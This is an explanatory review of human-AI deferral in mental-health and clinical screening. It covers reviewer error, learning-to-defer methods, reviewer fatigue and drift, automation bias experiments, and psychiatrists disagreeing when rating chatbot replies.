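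| ChatGPT trusted contact | Sends the conversation to reviewers, who may approve an alert | Yes, before every alert | None |

Without thresholds or miss rates, outsiders can only test these systems with invented conversations. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT's related alerts for parents this way in 2026. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the 450 test prompts led to two alerts, and that OpenAI disputed the findings. The result is worrying, but calculating a miss rate would require knowing how many of the prompts called for an alert, and Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* notes that some test accounts had no linked parent to notify.

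## Reviewers who disagree: deciding which cases a human should take

Most of the experiments described so far assumed that the human reviewer is always right. But real reviewers make mistakes, as the experts at Shout admitted when they rechecked volunteers' labels, and the cases a model defers are often hard for people too. Deferral improves decisions only if the reviewer does better than the model on the deferred cases.

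### When deferral helps

Suppose a service defers 100 cases. If the model would have been right on 60 of them and the reviewer is right on 55, deferral loses five correct decisions. If the figures are 75 and 95, it gains twenty. The earlier formula for team accuracy therefore becomes

team accuracy = model accuracy + review rate × (R − M)

Here R is the reviewer's accuracy on the deferred cases and M is the model's. A reviewer's accuracy on all cases is a poor substitute for R, because the deferred cases are harder.

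A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still be worth having if they make fewer serious errors. Suppose the model's 40 errors are 20 misses and 20 false alarms, and the reviewer's 45 errors are 5 misses and 40 false alarms. If a miss has a weight of 50 and a false alarm a weight of 1, as in the earlier example, the weighted total is 290 for the reviewer and 1,020 for the model.

Reviewer errors also change which scores a service should defer. With the same costs, and 0.5 for the review itself, the expected cost of reviewing a case with risk p is

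0.5 + 50p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

With a perfect reviewer, the service should review cases that score between 0.01 and 0.5. If the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, that range narrows to between 0.013 and 0.068. At a score of 0.20, the expected loss is then 1.58 for review and 0.80 for flagging the case immediately, because the reviewer would dismiss one in ten real emergencies. This assumes that a counsellor talks to everyone the service flags.

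Some recent designs still do not account for reviewer errors. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) built a system that passes questions from a small language model to a larger one, and then to a person if too much uncertainty remains. It treats the person's answer as correct and uses it to adjust its thresholds, so the person's mistakes would affect the thresholds too.

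### Discharge summaries with disputed labels

In the second half of their study, Popat and Ive allowed for mistakes by the reviewer. They trained an ensemble of recurrent networks to detect depression in 813 discharge summaries, averaging 208 words, from a Boston hospital. At least two teams, each made up of a resident physician and a clinical researcher, had independently labelled each summary, and the teams disagreed on about 10%.

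The researchers treated the majority label as correct and used the minority label as the simulated reviewer's answer. This reviewer was therefore right exactly when the teams agreed, which gave it an accuracy of about 90%, similar to the model's.

When the researchers deferred the summaries with the highest model uncertainty to a human reviewer, the model's F1 score on the remaining summaries rose by 3%. But the combined results of the model and the reviewer did not improve. The reviewer corrected some of the model's errors but introduced new ones on disputed summaries.

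They then ranked the summaries by

model uncertainty − human uncertainty

Human uncertainty is the variation ratio of the teams' labels, so one dissenting team out of three gives 0.33. This rule sends the reviewer cases that are hard for the model but easy for people. With up to 20% of summaries deferred, the combined F1 score rose by 5.5%.

Popat and Ive compare this gain with the 3% from the first rule, but the 3% doesn't include the reviewer's answers. Measured the same way as the new rule, the first rule gained almost nothing, so the new rule's advantage was larger than the paper suggests.

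However, the 5.5% gain relies on disagreement that the researchers already knew about. In practice, a service would have to predict the disagreement before anyone reviewed the case. Popat and Ive propose training a second model for this, but they had only 73 disputed summaries and judged that its predictions would be unreliable. The simulated reviewer also made mistakes on exactly the disputed summaries, so knowing which summaries were disputed meant knowing where the reviewer was wrong. A trained predictor would probably achieve a smaller gain.

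A real reviewer would also do better on disputed cases than the simulated one. If two of three teams agree, a randomly chosen team gives the majority label two-thirds of the time, so the model should keep such a summary only if it has more than a 67% chance of being right.

Popat and Ive mention another risk. When the model's uncertainty is low, their rule leaves the decision to the model, even if clinicians disagree about the case. That uncertainty may be low only because the model makes its predictions in a simplistic way. They suggest adding human uncertainty as a possible alternative. The table applies both rules to four invented cases.

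| Model uncertainty | Human uncertainty | Order of deferral if subtracted | Order of deferral if added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The third case could be a veiled reference to suicide that some clinicians recognize but the model confidently marks as safe. If the service subtracts human uncertainty, this case reaches a person last, even after a case that is easy for both the model and the clinicians.

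### Learning to defer

Learning to defer trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, using records of the reviewer's past decisions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method its standard form. The aim is to minimize the average of

(1 − r) × [model wrong] + r × [reviewer wrong]

Here r is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it doesn't, and each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The best rule defers a case whenever the reviewer's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the model's most likely answer. Chow's rule uses a fixed penalty for deferring, but here the penalty depends on how accurate the reviewer is on that kind of case.

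Because counts of errors are hard to minimize directly, Mozannar and Sontag add an output for deferral to the network, as in the Reddit classifier, and train it with the loss

−log p(correct label) − [reviewer right] × log p(defer)

The second term rewards deferral only on training cases that the reviewer got right. Suppose that a message has a 70% chance of being high-risk and the reviewer has an 80% chance of judging it correctly. The ideal outputs are 0.39 for "high-risk", 0.17 for "lower-risk" and 0.44 for "defer", so the system defers the message.

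Training the two parts together lets the classifier concentrate on cases where the reviewer is weak. This helps most when the classifier is simple or has little training data. With 2,000 training photographs, the jointly trained system and a simulated reviewer together classified 70.1% of test images correctly, compared with 62.3% when separate models estimated the classifier's and the reviewer's confidence.

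The advantage was much smaller on text. Mozannar and Sontag used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and simulated a reviewer who made more mistakes on tweets in African-American English. Joint training gave 92.9% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for separate confidence estimates, a difference that could be due to chance.

Every training case needs the text, the reviewer's decision and a correct label from someone other than the reviewer. The last requirement is a serious obstacle for crisis services that use their responders' own assessments as labels. The responders would then always appear right, and the best rule would be to defer every case to them.

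The reviewer doesn't have to assess every training case. In another experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for only 5,000 photographs, about 240 of them wrong. They trained a model on these answers to predict which of 50,000 others a person would get wrong. The combined system reached 96.3% accuracy, slightly above the human average of 95.2%. Popat and Ive had less than a third as many examples of human difficulty, with 73 disputed summaries.

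*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction sets instead of a trained deferral rule to find ambiguous cases, then sends each one to the expert who is best at telling the remaining labels apart. When data were scarce, this method matched or outperformed learned rules with up to 91.3% fewer expert labels.

### When reviewers change or tire

A deferral rule learned from one reviewer may not suit another. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, note that a standard system needs retraining whenever a reviewer joins or leaves. Their system can adapt to a new reviewer using a small sample of that person's decisions, if the person resembles the reviewers in the training data. This could help a service such as Sahar, which has many volunteers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses reviewers whose availability and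 expertise change over time.

A reviewer's accuracy can also change during a shift. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which the specificity of 197 radiologists reading mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They added a recurrent network that tracks a reviewer's recent results and defers less often to that reviewer when their accuracy drops. On tweets, with a simulated reviewer whose accuracy declined steadily, overall accuracy was 92.1% with this method and 90.7% with ordinary learning to defer.

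They also replayed the real answers of three people who had each labelled 200 photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In the simulations with photographs, withholding all feedback about the reviewer's accuracy lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, because the network had already learned how accuracy usually changed over a session. This is encouraging for crisis services, which rarely find out whether a reviewer was right. But feedback mattered more when the reviewer departed from the usual pattern.

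Deferring cases to reviewers can tire them. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulated reviewers whose accuracy rises as they settle into the work and then falls with every further case. When deciding whether to defer a case, their system accounts for how the added work will affect the reviewer's accuracy on later ones. At the same coverage, it outperformed methods that ignore fatigue, but it was tested only on images and with simulated reviewers.

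Leaving more cases to the model is a risky way for a crisis service to deal with tired reviewers. Mou and colleagues warn that it reduces human oversight if the model is also wrong. Giving reviewers a break or bringing in a fresh one would avoid that problem.

### Telling reviewers that the model deferred

Estimates of a reviewer's accuracy usually come from people working without a model. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether people perform differently when they know that a model has deferred. They showed 198 people 80 photographs from wildlife cameras and asked whether each contained an animal. The model had deferred all 80, and its predictions were right on half of them. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four kinds of message.

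| Information shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

*The last two figures follow from the paper's published averages.*

Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew the model had deferred. Seeing the model's prediction did more harm than good, raising accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right but lowering it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already tended to agree with the correct predictions before seeing them, so the wrong ones could change more of their answers.

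The experiment also shows that a reviewer's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases. Individual volunteers who had labelled the wider collection were right about 96% of the time. The people in the experiment were less experienced, but the deferred images were also much harder, and people tended to get the same ones wrong as the model. The model was right on 57.7% of the full set of deferred images. At the accuracy people achieved without seeing a prediction, they would have been right on about 60%, so deferral would have gained only about two correct decisions per 100 images.

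Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results apply to other tasks, and a later experiment with clinicians had a less favourable result. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

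The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one randomly chosen group saw all the model's predictions. The other group saw a message saying that the model deferred in place of all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The table compares decisions on the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

| Information shown | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
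|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Model's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Deferral message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The message prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Accuracy was 55% with the message and 62% without AI. That difference was not significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. The clinicians had all confirmed beforehand that deferral didn't mean the patient was free of the condition. Some may still have taken it that way, or paid more attention to the conditions with visible predictions. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had.

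A crisis service that scores several risks at once, such as suicide and domestic violence, could run into the same problem. If the screen shows a high score for one and a deferral message for the other, the reviewer may overlook the deferred risk. The service should test its wording on known high-risk cases and count misses separately, since overall accuracy could hide the harm.

### Psychiatrists who disagree about chatbot replies

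More training doesn't necessarily make reviewers agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first practised together for 90 minutes, then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 count as poor. Agreement was lowest on how clearly a reply stated the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 because they seldom said they came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

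In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities: avoiding direct harm, keeping the person engaged enough to seek help, and fitting the reply to the person's culture and circumstances. They knew nothing about the user, so each had to imagine who would read the reply. An average of their scores may not match any one psychiatrist's judgment.

According to the abstract, replies about suicide and self-harm caused the most disagreement. But in the full results, replies that might reinforce hallucinations had a slightly higher average deviation (0.602 points) than those about suicidal thoughts (0.598) or self-harm (0.566). The lowest figure was 0.461, for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, so the differences between topics were modest.

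The low correlations also exaggerate how far apart the ratings were. If most replies deserve similar scores, even small differences between raters account for much of the variation. The psychiatrist who was strictest about the chatbot's limits gave an average of 4.73 for severity of harm. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that the psychiatrist saw more harm than the others did, but in their rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm.

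The psychiatrists were rating replies, not the risk to the people who wrote the messages. Agreement on risk can be much better, as it was between the psychologists and volunteers at Sahar (kappa 0.73). The study is still a warning for services whose reviewers decide what to do as well as how serious a case is, because two counsellors may agree that someone is at risk but disagree about whether to call the police.

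### Why disputed cases may still belong with a person

The people in these experiments judged fixed material, but a counsellor in a live conversation can ask questions. If someone writes "I can't do this any more", their next message may make clear whether they are talking about a job or suicide. Disagreement about a stored message is therefore better evidence of how little information the text contains than of how well a counsellor would judge the risk after asking.

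This can reverse the result of the first example. Suppose the model would be right on 60 of 100 disputed messages, and a reviewer who only reads them would be right on 55. If asking a question lets the reviewer get 80 right, deferral gains 20 correct decisions instead of losing 5. Mozannar and Sontag make a similar point about experts who have information the model lacks. In one of their examples, the expert can separate cases that the classifier could not separate with any amount of training data.

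Subtracting human uncertainty may therefore make sense when reviewers read finished records, as with the discharge summaries. In a live service, it could keep a counsellor away from the people whose messages most need a follow-up question. Adding human uncertainty is safer there, if the service can predict disagreement at all.

A direct question does not always identify people at high risk, because some deny suicidal thoughts and others leave before they answer. A chatbot or an online form can also ask the question, so the case for a human depends partly on how well a counsellor interprets the answer and responds to it. A reviewer who sees only a finished transcript can neither ask the question nor respond to the answer.

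None of these experiments measured how much a follow-up question improves a reviewer's judgement. A service could find out by having counsellors record their assessment of a deferred message before they reply and again after the conversation. Experts who hadn't seen either assessment could then judge the risk from the full conversation. If the counsellors' second assessments were no closer to the experts' judgement than their first, the ability to ask follow-up questions would be a weak reason to send disputed cases to a person.
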